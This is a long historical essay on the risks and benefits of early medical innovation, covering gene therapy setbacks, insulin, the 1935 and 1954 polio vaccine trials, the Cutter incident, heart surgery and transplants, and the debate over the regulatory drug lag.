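In 1999 a Paris team led by Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo began treating boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1). These boys cannot make working T cells, the white blood cells that coordinate much of the immune response, and without treatment they usually die of infections in infancy. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling usually cures the disease, but most of the boys have no matched sibling.

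The doctors removed blood-forming stem cells from each boy's marrow, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells. The disease suited this method unusually well because only the corrected cells could develop into T cells, so a few of them could build an immune system. A liver, by contrast, needs the gene in many of its cells. In 2000 the team reported the first unequivocal success of gene therapy in a genetic disease. Adrian Thrasher's team in London soon began a similar trial.

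The two teams treated 20 boys, and about 17 gained working immune systems. Five of the boys developed leukaemia two to six years after treatment. Chemotherapy brought four into remission, and the fifth died. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that, in the leukaemia cells, investigators found the new gene inserted near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive blood cells to multiply.

Researchers had known that a retrovirus could do this, but they thought it very unlikely. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, so a vector that inserts itself at random has about a one in 30,000 chance of landing within 50,000 letters of *LMO2*. But the risk to a patient adds up over all the cells he receives, and it can be large even when the risk from each cell is tiny. A boy who received 10 million altered cells would have over 300 with an insertion that close, though most such cells evidently do no harm, because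 a cell needs further mutations to become cancerous.

Many doctors regard these trials as justified despite the leukaemias. The main alternative was a half-matched transplant from a parent, and at the time about one child in four died despite it. At that rate, about five of the 20 boys would have died, whereas leukaemia from the gene therapy killed one. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, the boys were not randomly assigned to treatments, and chemotherapy is itself a serious harm. *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*, a 2006 review, makes the general point that gene therapy trials should be compared with the treatments patients would otherwise receive, which were often inadequate or dangerous.

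This reasoning also counts against the Philadelphia trial. Gelsinger had a treatment that mostly worked and could expect no benefit from the vector, whereas the boys in Paris and London were likely to die without some risky procedure. The same reasoning would have counted against gene therapy for a boy with a sibling who was a matched donor.

What doctors learned from the leukaemias changed what they could justify. In January 2003, after the second French case, the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the agency relaxed the halt that April, after its advisers discussed safeguards for patients with life-threatening diseases.

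### Safer vectors and approved treatments

Researchers learned to sequence the DNA on either side of each inserted gene to find out which insertions were dangerous. Repeated blood tests could then show whether the descendants of one altered cell were outgrowing the rest. Researchers also redesigned retroviruses so that the viruses' strongest on-switches stop working after insertion. Many moved to lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV, which are less likely to insert next to the switches of other genes.

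In 2014 the French and British teams and American colleagues reported on nine boys with SCID-X1 who had received a redesigned retrovirus. One died of an infection he already had. Seven of the other eight recovered T cells, and none of the eight had developed leukaemia after one to three years. But even if the old risk of one in four had still applied, there would have been about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no leukaemia in eight boys. Some of the earlier leukaemias had also taken longer than that follow-up to appear. Because of such delays, the FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after a treatment that inserts genes.

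That caution was reasonable. In 2022 the FDA approved Skysona, which uses a redesigned lentivirus, for boys with a fatal inherited brain disease. By 2024 doctors had reported blood cancers in seven of the 67 boys in its trials. The virus carried a strong genetic switch to turn on the added gene, and the switch could also turn on neighbouring genes.

Most researchers replaced adenoviruses with adeno-associated virus (AAV) for injection into the body. AAV is smaller, causes no known disease, provokes a weaker immune response and usually leaves the gene it carries outside the chromosomes. Wilson's laboratory played a large part in this change. Scientific American reported that by 2009 the laboratory had identified 120 new AAVs and sent them to 700 investigators.

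The FDA approved an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy, which kills many untreated infants, in 2019. In 2023 it approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits the patient's blood stem cells. Regeneron's gene therapy for hearing loss has followed, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy*. Such treatments can be extremely expensive. Fayuvi, the Sanfilippo treatment that the FDA approved in September 2026, has a list price of $3.95 million (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*).

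Gelsinger's own disease, OTC deficiency, may be next. In March 2026 Ultragenyx (2026) announced results from a phase 3 trial of a gene therapy for it. The therapy uses AAV8, a virus that Wilson's laboratory discovered. Fierce Biotech's *Ultragenyx gene therapy hits co-primary endpoint in phase 3 rare disease study* reports that the trial enrolled 37 patients, and that after 36 weeks ammonia levels were 18 per cent lower with the treatment than with a placebo. That is a modest effect. The trial's other main measure, at 64 weeks, is whether patients can reduce or stop their usual treatment.

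### Did one death cost the field ten years?

People often say that Gelsinger's death set gene therapy back by a decade. According to a news article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the case hobbled the field for years.

The reaction was severe. In January 2000 the FDA closed all seven trials at Wilson's institute, and the institute shut in 2002. The reaction also uncovered real problems elsewhere. After the agencies reminded researchers of their duty to report adverse events, the NIH received nearly 700 reports, including some about earlier deaths. The advisory committee still recommended that adenovirus trials continue, with more caution. These made up about a quarter of the 372 gene transfer trials registered with the NIH in February 2000.

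A worldwide register kept by *The Journal of Gene Medicine* lists roughly a hundred new gene therapy trials a year in the first half of the 2000s, close to the number for 1999, so researchers clearly did not abandon the field. Funding or ambition could still have fallen without lowering the count, for example if nervous investors kept paying for small trials but not large ones.

The technical problems would have caused a long delay anyway. Wilson's group first described AAV8 in 2002. The leukaemias occurred in European trials that had already begun and had nothing to do with Penn, and the redesigned retrovirus for SCID-X1 had no published results until 2014. Wilson himself told Scientific American that the death triggered a decline that was coming regardless. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the dates support it. The death may even have led to safer vectors sooner, because it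 pushed his laboratory to look for them.

So the backlash probably explains a small part of the lost decade, perhaps a few years for particular trials and laboratories. That can still be a large cost, and it falls on people who had no part in the original trial:

*cost of backlash ≈ years of delay due to the backlash alone × people the treatment would have helped each year*

If a backlash delays a treatment by two years and the treatment would save 50 children a year, 100 children die because of the delay. A full account of the harm from premature use should include such deaths as well as the harm to the first users. Orkin and Motulsky had also warned researchers of this risk, saying that exaggerated claims could hinder the field.

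### High doses and the Sarepta deaths

AAV reduced the danger of an immune reaction, but some danger remained, partly because researchers began using far more virus. Treating a muscle disease took large doses because the vector had to reach muscles throughout the body. In 2018 Wilson's group reported that very high doses of an AAV vector had caused liver failure and shock in a monkey. In 2020 and 2021 four boys died in a trial of high-dose AAV for the muscle disease X-linked myotubular myopathy.

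Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in early adulthood. Its standard dose is about 133 trillion virus particles per kilogram, more than 200 times what Gelsinger received, though of a much milder virus. In 2023 the FDA approved it for boys aged four and five because it made their muscles produce a shortened form of the protein they lack. A larger trial then failed to show a significant improvement in movement on its main measure. In 2024 Peter Marks, the official in charge of gene therapies, overruled his own reviewers and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

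Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and Sarepta disclosed the deaths in March and June 2025. In July the company confirmed the death of a 51-year-old man in a trial of a related treatment that used the same type of virus. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company at first refused, then agreed. About a week later, it resumed shipments for boys who could walk. In November 2025 the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning, for liver failure.

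The patients who died seem to have been outside the group the evidence covered, as with thalidomide. The main trials had enrolled younger boys who could walk. Doctors set the dose by weight, so a teenager receives far more virus in total than a small child, and there was little evidence on how well an older patient's liver would tolerate it. The argument for the wider approval was that these patients were losing strength they would never recover and had few other options. That would be a good reason to accept a serious risk if the treatment had clearly worked. By July 2026, sales of Elevidys were falling and Sarepta was appointing a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

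### Treatments designed for one patient

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which, like OTC deficiency, prevents the liver from clearing ammonia. Doctors at the city's children's hospital and Penn designed a gene editor to correct one of his mutations. By then he was on the list for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared the treatment after a week's review, according to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). Tiny fat particles, rather than a virus, carried the editor, so he could receive three doses, starting with a low one in February 2025. He was soon able to eat more protein and take less medicine.

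Wilson's team had rejected newborns with a disease closely related to KJ's because of doubts about their parents' consent. KJ's parents faced much the same pressure, but he could benefit, and his doctors could start with a low dose and give more doses later. Given what they knew, this early use was justified, though a single patient with no control cannot show how often the treatment would succeed.

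FDA officials want to make such treatments routine. In February 2026 the agency published a draft policy, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), for diseases too rare for a randomised trial. Developers would have to identify the genetic fault, show that the treatment acts on it, confirm that the edit took place and compare treated patients against good records of how the disease progresses without treatment. For full approval, they would also need evidence of improvement in patients, or in a measure known to predict it. According to the FDA, a developer could then add versions for mutations that the original trial did not include.

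The FDA has since extended the approach. In a draft on cell and gene therapies, it explains how developers can reuse existing safety data for related products. In October 2026, the agency proposed a framework for "plug and play" treatments that would help different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*).

A strong argument for the policy is that waiting for a conventional trial would leave some of these children untreated for life. But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence of safety. The OTC trial also had a plausible mechanism, since the patients lacked a gene and the vector supplied it. Gelsinger died from his body's response to the virus, which the reasoning about the gene did not cover. Requiring proof that an edit occurred removes one source of the self-deception that the 1995 panel complained about, but it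 cannot reveal a rare immune reaction when only a handful of patients are treated.

Reusing the same delivery particles and editor could help with that, because safety records from many small groups would accumulate. But each new version directs the editor to a different stretch of DNA, and the editor may cut or alter other places by mistake. The FDA has issued a separate draft on finding such errors by sequencing. If an error causes cancer, the cancer could take years to appear, judging by the cases of the boys in Paris and London, and other children may have received versions of the same treatment by then.

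## Early uses that succeeded and fields that paused

KJ Muldoon's doctors gave him a low first dose of his gene-editing treatment and watched the result before giving him more. Doctors in Toronto took a similar approach with insulin in 1922, after much less testing, and it is hard to argue that they should have waited.

### Insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. Before 1922, most children with the disease died within a year or two. Doctors could delay death with a near-starvation diet devised by the American physician Frederick Allen. According to *Editorial Notes* (1922), from a British medical journal, even doctors who used the diet thought it only enabled a patient "to bend before the storm".

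Frederick Banting, a surgeon, and Charles Best, a student, made a pancreas extract that lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs. Their team presented the results on 30 December 1921, according to *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates*. Twelve days later, doctors at Toronto General Hospital injected the extract into Leonard Thompson, a dying 14-year-old. His blood sugar fell by about a quarter. But he felt no better, and an abscess formed where the needle had gone in, so the doctors stopped the injections.

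James Collip, a biochemist who had joined the team that December, was already trying to purify the extract. Most of the unwanted protein drops out of the solution at about 80 per cent alcohol. On 19 January, according to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, Collip found that the active substance drops out above 90 per cent. He could therefore remove the protein first and then collect the active substance.

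Thompson received the purified extract on 23 January. Within a day his blood sugar fell from 520 milligrams per 100 millilitres to 120, close to normal. He lived another 13 years. According to *The Nobel Prize of Physiology or Medicine, 1923*, six more patients received the extract in February, and more than fifty had received it by the end of the year.

Nobody had run a controlled trial of the insulin extract before Thompson received it. Banting had tried it on himself, but that might have shown only whether it was immediately poisonous and little else. Thompson had almost nothing to lose, though, and doctors could tell within hours whether the extract was working. Blood sugar falls soon after an injection and rises again as the insulin wears off, so they could compare each patient's levels with and without it. A bad batch of insulin would injure only the few patients who had just received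 it, whereas the number of X-ray users could multiply several times before the first cancers appeared.

The doctors could also adjust the dose. Too much insulin causes sweating, confusion and eventually convulsions, but sugar reverses these effects within minutes if someone recognises them in time.

Quick blood tests were still fairly new when the Toronto doctors used them. Georg Zuelzer, a Berlin doctor, had treated a few diabetic patients with pancreatic extract around 1908. Some improved, but he gave up because of fevers and other severe reactions. In later animal tests, his extract caused convulsions. These may have been a sign of low blood sugar, which would mean the extract was working too well, but Zuelzer did not have the quick tests used in Toronto.

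Insulin might still have caused some slow harm that no one could have detected in 1922. That hardly mattered for Thompson, who was dying without it, just as a cancer that might develop years later hardly matters to a man already dying of prostate cancer. The argument for taking insulin was weaker for older people with mild diabetes, who could often live for years on a careful diet and had more to fear from an extract of uncertain strength.

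Producing enough insulin proved harder than showing that it worked. When Collip tried to make larger batches in early 1922, his process stopped working, and for weeks the hospital had almost none. The University of Toronto's governors owned the patents and used them to control quality by licensing manufacturers and testing samples of their insulin. Laboratories measured its strength by its effect on rabbits' blood sugar. The American firm Eli Lilly brought out the first commercial product about a year after Thompson's treatment. It kept alive patients who would otherwise have died, even though, as *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* notes, it wore off quickly, could cause allergic reactions and carried a high risk of low blood sugar.

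### The polio vaccines of 1935

Doctors give vaccines to healthy people, most of whom would never have developed the disease. Polio, a viral infection that can paralyse the limbs and breathing muscles, terrified parents, but even in an epidemic it paralysed only a small fraction of children. A vaccine that harmed one child in a thousand could therefore do more damage than polio.

Two American teams offered polio vaccines in 1935. Maurice Brodie, working with William Park in New York, killed the virus with formalin, a solution of formaldehyde. John Kolmer in Philadelphia used live virus that he believed he had weakened. Both made their vaccines from the ground-up spinal cords of infected monkeys.

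Kolmer, Klugh and Rule (1935), in *A Successful Method for Vaccination Against Acute Anterior Poliomyelitis*, described tests on 18 monkeys, 25 children, including Kolmer's own sons, and two of the researchers. None of the 27 people fell ill, and they declared the vaccine "perfectly safe" and ready for use. But if a vaccine gave polio to one person in a thousand, there would be about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no cases in a group of 27. Even if it gave polio to one in ten, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Ten of the children already had antibodies against polio, so they were probably at little risk from the virus.

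The paper contained a stronger reason for doubt. Monkeys developed polio about eight days after Kolmer injected fresh virus into their brains, and nine to twelve days after he injected the vaccine instead. The chemical treatment had slowed the virus slightly but not disabled it. For safety, he was relying on small doses given under the skin and on the hope that passing the strain through many monkeys had made it harmless to people.

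Brodie had a different problem. Benison's *Tom Rivers* (1967), a book of interviews with a virologist at the Rockefeller Institute, includes a note from Peter Olitsky, who had repeated both teams' experiments on monkeys. Olitsky found that the vaccine itself could cause polio if the chemicals acted too briefly, but if they acted long enough to kill the virus, the monkeys produced antibodies and still rarely resisted virus injected into their brains. Rivers also recalled a colleague telling him that Brodie's vaccine was sloppily made.

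*The Making Of The Polio Vaccine*, in Invention & Technology, reports that about 9,000 people received Brodie's vaccine and 12,000 received Kolmer's, though other counts are lower. James Leake of the US Public Health Service then listed twelve people, aged from five months to 20 years, who had developed paralytic polio within two weeks of vaccination. Six of them died. *Poliomyelitis Following Vaccination Against This Disease* (2014), a blog post on Leake's paper, explains that coincidence was unlikely because the victims had not been near an epidemic and their paralysis tended to begin in the part of the body that had been injected. The evidence was strong against Kolmer's vaccine but much weaker against Brodie's.

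Kolmer later counted nine polio cases among 10,725 vaccinated people, or 84 per 100,000. In four towns that the Public Health Service studied that summer, 74 children per 100,000 caught polio. These figures come from different places and age groups, but they suggest that a dose of Kolmer's vaccine was about as dangerous as a summer near an epidemic. Even if the vaccine had prevented every natural case, it would have done little net good that year.

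The only rigorous attempt to find out whether Brodie's vaccine worked took place in the four towns. In *Results of field studies with the Brodie poliomyelitis vaccine* (Gilliam and Onstott, 1936), two Public Health Service doctors describe asking parents to apply, then dividing the applicants into a vaccine group and a control group. Of 1,452 applicants, only 458 received the vaccine. Half of those had marked local reactions, including 14 abscesses. Nobody in either group caught polio, so the study could not show whether the vaccine protected against it.

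Gilliam and Onstott calculated how many children they would have needed to test one vaccine. At 74 cases per 100,000, a control group of 13,500 would have about ten cases. If the vaccine was 80 per cent effective, a vaccinated group of the same size would have about two, and chance would seldom produce such a large difference. The trial would have needed 27,000 children, half of them vaccinated. Brodie and Kolmer together vaccinated more than 13,500 people, but nobody learned whether either vaccine worked.

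Careful trials were unusual at the time but possible. In the same years, Pearl Kendrick and Grace Eldering tested a whooping cough vaccine in Michigan by matching each vaccinated child with an unvaccinated one of the same age, sex and district, according to *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine*.

At a meeting in St Louis in November 1935, Leake accused Kolmer of murder. Rivers thought both vaccines would have been abandoned within a year anyway, but that Leake ended their use immediately. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that work on a polio vaccine then stopped for some time.

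Both ideas were sound. Jonas Salk later succeeded with a killed vaccine and Albert Sabin with a live one. But in 1935 nobody knew there were three types of poliovirus, each requiring its own protection, and researchers could not grow the virus in quantity outside living animals. They solved both problems in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

### The 1954 field trial

Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, began testing his polio vaccine on people in 1952, starting with children who had already had polio and so were at less risk from any live virus left in the vaccine. After further tests on children produced antibodies without apparent harm, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that paid for the work, planned a national trial.

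The organisers of the polio vaccine trial first proposed to vaccinate second-grade pupils, who were about seven years old, and compare them with pupils in the grades above and below. Some state health departments objected that a doctor who knew a child had been vaccinated might hesitate to diagnose polio in a doubtful case, and that families who volunteered might differ from those who did not. They insisted on a placebo trial in which neither families nor doctors knew whether a child had received the vaccine or an inactive injection. The organisers eventually used both designs, in different areas.

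Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* why the polio vaccine trial had to be so large. With 40,000 children in each group and a vaccine that halved the risk, there might be 20 cases among the unvaccinated children and 10 among the vaccinated, a difference that chance could easily produce. Polio also varied greatly from year to year. A useless vaccine introduced in 1932 would have looked excellent, because the number of cases fell by more than two-thirds that year.

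The organisers had a recent precedent, a placebo trial in more than 55,000 children of gamma globulin, a blood product containing antibodies. *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) reports that the researchers publicised the trial so effectively that they struggled to control it, and that they later concealed the extent of the problems.

About 1.8 million children were in the grades covered by the Salk trial, though most received no injection. Those who took part were due three injections between April and June 1954. An evaluation centre at the University of Michigan then tracked polio cases until the end of the year and classified each one without knowing whether the child had received the vaccine. Its report, *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, gives these results for paralytic polio:

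| Area and group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Other areas: vaccinated second grade | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

In the placebo areas, the vaccine prevented about 72 per cent of paralytic cases. It made no clear difference to milder, non-paralytic illness, some of which probably had other causes. The other design gave a lower figure, 62 per cent, because its control group included children whose parents would not have volunteered. In the placebo areas, such children had 36 paralytic cases per 100,000, fewer than the volunteers who received a placebo. Volunteers tended to come from better-off families. Meier explains that children in less hygienic homes often caught the virus as babies, while their mothers'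 antibodies still protected them, and so became immune.

Some people had objected to giving children a placebo injection that could not help them. The objection was serious, because 82 more children developed paralytic polio in the placebo group than in the vaccinated group. But the other design left more than three children unvaccinated as controls for each child vaccinated, and it would have produced a less convincing answer.

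### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955 the evaluation centre announced the results, and the government licensed the vaccine within a day. By the end of the month, vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer in California, was paralysing children. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the disaster to live virus that survived the formaldehyde treatment in some batches.

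Salk expected formaldehyde to destroy roughly the same proportion of the remaining virus in each period of time. Manufacturers could measure the decline over the first few days and calculate when almost none would be left. But virus in clumps or sediment could escape the chemical, so the real decline could slow. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book about the case, Treanor (2006) says the manufacturers did not completely understand the process. Treating the virus for longer might have made the vaccine safer but less effective, which was the same problem Olitsky had found in 1935.

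Testing the finished vaccine was a weak safeguard. Suppose a 40-litre batch contains one live virus particle per litre, spread at random, and a laboratory tests half a litre. The chance of finding no live virus is

*e^(−1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61*

The batch would pass about three times in five, although it contained 40 live particles. A larger batch at the same concentration would contain more live particles, but the same test would be no more likely to detect one.

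Before the 1954 trial, the manufacturer, government scientists and Salk's laboratory all checked each batch, and manufacturers had to produce a run of consecutive batches without live virus. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests and no longer required the consecutive run. Cutter had not supplied vaccine for the trial. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in samples of Cutter's vaccine in 1954 and warned her superiors. There was good evidence for giving children Salk's vaccine, but not for accepting Cutter's vaccine as equivalent.

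Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, linked 204 cases of polio and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. Only 79 of the patients had been vaccinated. Another 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were other contacts, so much of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to the vaccine. About three-quarters of the cases were paralytic. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives a later estimate of 220,000 infections, most of which caused no paralysis.

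The harm was concentrated in a few batches. Two batches that went to schools accounted for 67 cases among 44,000 injections, or 152 per 100,000. The other school batches together caused about 12 cases per 100,000 injections, and two of them caused none. An average over all manufacturers would have made the danger look much smaller.

Investigators recognised the pattern quickly because vaccinated children usually fell ill within two weeks, often with paralysis starting in the injected limb. By 27 April they knew of only six cases but could already predict an outbreak of 100 or more. The next day the government set up a national surveillance unit, and on 7 May the government recommended suspending all polio vaccination. By then doctors had given more than four million injections.

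New batches became available from 13 May under stricter safety standards, and health officials tracked every reported case by batch number. They found no sign of further dangerous batches that year. In upstate New York, children vaccinated in 1954 or 1955 had 4.0 paralytic cases per 100,000, compared with 20.9 among unvaccinated children. The groups were not randomised, but the difference is consistent with the trial's results. Meier nevertheless thought the interruption had slowed public acceptance of the vaccine.

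### Mitral valve surgery

In *The Clinical Moratorium* (1970), the historian of science Judith Swazey and the sociologist Renée Fox gave the name "clinical moratorium" to a period of weeks to years in which doctors stop using a still experimental treatment on patients. People who propose pausing AI development now also use the word *moratorium*, usually to mean a formal agreement or a legal ban, whereas the medical halts that Swazey and Fox studied were mostly informal.

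Surgery for mitral stenosis is the main example of a field that paused after an early success. Rheumatic fever can scar the valve between the two left chambers of the heart, so that its flaps stick together and blood backs up into the lungs. In May 1923 Elliott Cutler, a Boston surgeon, pushed a small knife through the heart wall of a severely ill girl and cut the valve. She survived for more than four years. Cutler then tried an instrument that removed a piece of the valve, but this replaced the blockage with a severe leak. Surgeons operated on about ten patients with mitral stenosis between 1923 and 1928, and most died within days. Cutler stopped, and nobody is known to have tried again for well over a decade.

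No authority had banned the operation. Cutler's own results discouraged him, and many heart specialists believed that the real disease was in the heart muscle, so opening the valve would achieve little. These specialists also controlled which patients reached a surgeon. In London in 1925, Henry Souttar opened a girl's valve with his finger instead of cutting out tissue. She recovered, but physicians sent him no more patients for the operation. Ten patients were too few to show whether his method was better than Cutler's, and without referrals he could not find out.

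In the meantime, surgeons learned to operate on the large vessels near the heart, and doctors began measuring pressures inside its chambers with a thin tube, which helped show how much damage a narrowed valve did. Blood transfusion, anaesthesia and antibiotics also made chest surgery safer. During the Second World War Dwight Harken, an American army surgeon, removed bullets and shell fragments from in and around the hearts of more than a hundred soldiers without losing a patient. These operations showed that a surgeon could safely handle the heart, though they did not prove that he could repair a diseased valve.

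Charles Bailey resumed operating on the mitral valve in Philadelphia in 1945. His first patients died, and hospitals began to bar him from repeating the operation. On 10 June 1948 he scheduled two operations at different hospitals, so that a death in the morning could not prevent the afternoon operation. The first patient died and the second recovered. Harken operated successfully in Boston six days later, as did Russell Brock in London that September.

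The survival of Bailey's last patient does not show that he was right to operate on her, though he is often admired for his persistence. A better defence is that his patients were gravely ill and that separating the valve's fused edges, as he did, made more sense than removing part of the valve. The way he avoided the hospitals' objections is harder to defend, because a moratorium works only if colleagues can stop an overconfident surgeon.

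Harken also came close to stopping after several early deaths. Laurence Ellis, a cardiologist who referred patients to him, persuaded him to continue by arguing that the patients had no other hope. Results improved as surgeons gained experience and chose patients who were not already close to death. Within a few years, the operation killed only a few per cent of such patients.

### Heart transplants

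By the mid-1960s surgeons had learned from animal experiments how to stitch in a new heart. In Mississippi in 1964, James Hardy put a chimpanzee's heart into a man who was in shock and had already lost a leg. The heart could not maintain his circulation, and he died an hour later, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*.

Christiaan Barnard performed the first heart transplant from one person to another in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. His patient, Louis Washkansky, was 54 and had advanced heart failure. The doctors gave him radiation and several drugs to stop his immune system from attacking the new heart. He died of pneumonia and acute rejection on the eighteenth day after the operation, according to *Heart Transplant*. Doctors were trying to balance these two risks, since stronger treatment against rejection left patients more exposed to infection.

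Dozens of surgical teams around the world performed more than 100 heart transplants over the next year, and many teams did only one or two. Any experienced heart team could do the surgery, but hardly anyone knew how to manage rejection afterwards. *Heart Transplant Rejection* reports that interest fell rapidly once the poor survival became obvious. In 1970 surgeons performed fewer than twenty transplants.

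Like Leonard Thompson, heart transplant patients would probably have died soon without treatment, but their doctors had much less control over what happened next. They looked for rejection mainly in electrical recordings of the heartbeat, which might not change until the heart was already damaged. They could adjust the drugs that suppressed the immune system, but those drugs were crude, and nobody could undo the operation. A few experienced teams had good reason to try transplants on patients with no alternative, but it was premature for dozens of teams to do so at once.

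*The Courage to Fail* (Fox and Swazey, 1974) examines the retreat from heart transplantation. No international body or general law imposed it. Some teams stopped because their patients kept dying, and referrals and donor hearts became harder to obtain. Unusually, the Montreal Heart Institute publicly announced a halt. The slowdown in gene therapy after 1999 was more formal because American regulators closed particular trials, but researchers elsewhere continued, as some heart transplant teams had.

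Four centres kept transplanting hearts through most of the 1970s, led by Norman Shumway at Stanford, Richard Lower in Virginia, Barnard in Cape Town and Christian Cabrol in Paris. Barnard's first ten patients did better than most. Four lived for more than 18 months, according to *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*. Of those four, Dorothy Fisher lived for over 13 years and Dirk van Zyl for over 23. Van Zyl was back at work within three months. Barnard's team also learned which patients were most likely to benefit.

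In 1973 Philip Caves, a surgeon at Stanford, proposed using a biopsy to check whether a patient's body was rejecting a transplanted heart. A doctor passes a thin instrument through a vein into the heart and removes tiny pieces of muscle to examine under a microscope. This can reveal rejection before the heart begins to fail, and it can spare patients strong drugs they don't need. At Stanford, the share of transplant patients alive after a year rose from roughly a fifth in the late 1960s to about two-thirds a decade later. Better selection of patients also contributed to this rise.

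Cyclosporine, which acts more selectively than earlier drugs on the immune cells responsible for rejection, came into use around 1980. One-year survival after a heart transplant reached about 80 per cent in experienced centres, and other hospitals resumed the operation. Surgeons were soon performing more than 2,000 a year worldwide.

The pause was more complete for transplants of the heart and lungs together. Surgeons tried three between 1968 and 1971, and no patient lived more than a few weeks. Bruce Reitz and his colleagues at Stanford then worked on monkeys. They first removed and replaced each animal's own organs to perfect the surgery, and later transplanted organs between animals. With cyclosporine, they achieved long-term survival in the monkeys. *Heart-lung transplantation* describes how they returned to patients in March 1981. The first patient, Mary Gohlke, lived for five years.

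## The costs of waiting too long

Most hospitals stopped performing heart transplants around 1970. The pause probably caused few additional deaths at first, because most transplant patients were dying within a year anyway. Once cyclosporine had made the operation far more successful, hospitals that still refused to perform it were losing patients they could have saved. The harm from waiting depends on how well a treatment works, and people are usually waiting because they don't yet know that.

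Critics of drug regulation argue that officials consistently underrate this cost. Their argument has three premises:

1. Delaying a treatment that works takes its benefit away from a definite group of people, such as everyone who dies of the disease in the meantime.
2. These losses are harder to see than injuries. When a drug injures a child, a doctor may connect the two. A patient who dies because a drug is unavailable seems simply to have died of the disease.
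3. The public therefore blames regulators for the bad drugs they approve and seldom for the good drugs they hold back.

If all three are true, regulators will tend to demand more evidence than is good for patients. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* makes this case against the FDA, and supporters of driverless cars make a similar argument about road deaths. Frances Kelsey became famous for holding up thalidomide, but it is hard to think of an official known for approving a good drug early. The withdrawal of radium-224, which may have deprived people with spinal disease of an effective painkiller, attracted little attention.

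The first premise holds only for drugs that work better than what patients already have, because a country loses little by going without a drug of little value. Irene Papanicolas, who led a study of where new medicines are available, told the Brown University School of Public Health (2026) that "not all new medications are equally important from a medical standpoint".

The harm from waiting is often harder to see than the harm from adopting a technology too early, but slow injuries can be just as hard to see. Some spondylitis patients treated with radium-224 developed leukaemia, and nobody could say which cases the treatment had caused. People waiting for a drug can also make themselves very visible, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s.

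Regulators also come under pressure to approve products. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had argued against approval, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency told the manufacturer to run a safety study in 300 patients after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. The FDA has meanwhile found dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

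Even if all three premises are true, they don't show how large the bias is. Companies have a strong interest in presenting their drugs favourably, and a regulator's excess caution may only offset that.

### The drug lag

Economists and pharmacologists tried to measure the harm caused by caution after 1962, when US law began to require proof that a new drug worked. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached the two countries over the following decade. He found that nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap that became known as the *drug lag*. Regulation's *Rx* (1979), an update from the Rochester team, found a similar ratio up to 1979.

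A count of drugs doesn't measure health, so Wardell also estimated deaths. British doctors could prescribe nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, from the mid-1960s. It never went on sale in the United States, where a similar drug, flurazepam, arrived about five years later. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, reports his estimate that the delay led to more than 3,700 American deaths because people kept using more dangerous sedatives. The estimate holds only if most of those people would have switched, and if those who overdosed deliberately would not have killed themselves another way. The same reasoning would have favoured thalidomide in 1960, because it was a sleeping pill that seemed almost impossible to overdose on.

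Britain's faster drug approvals led to more toxic reactions. From 1970 British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug that American regulators never approved. It damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate the cost of the 1962 law. American companies had introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. This formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He valued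 the missing drugs by what people would have paid for them, then subtracted the money the law had saved patients from wasting on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

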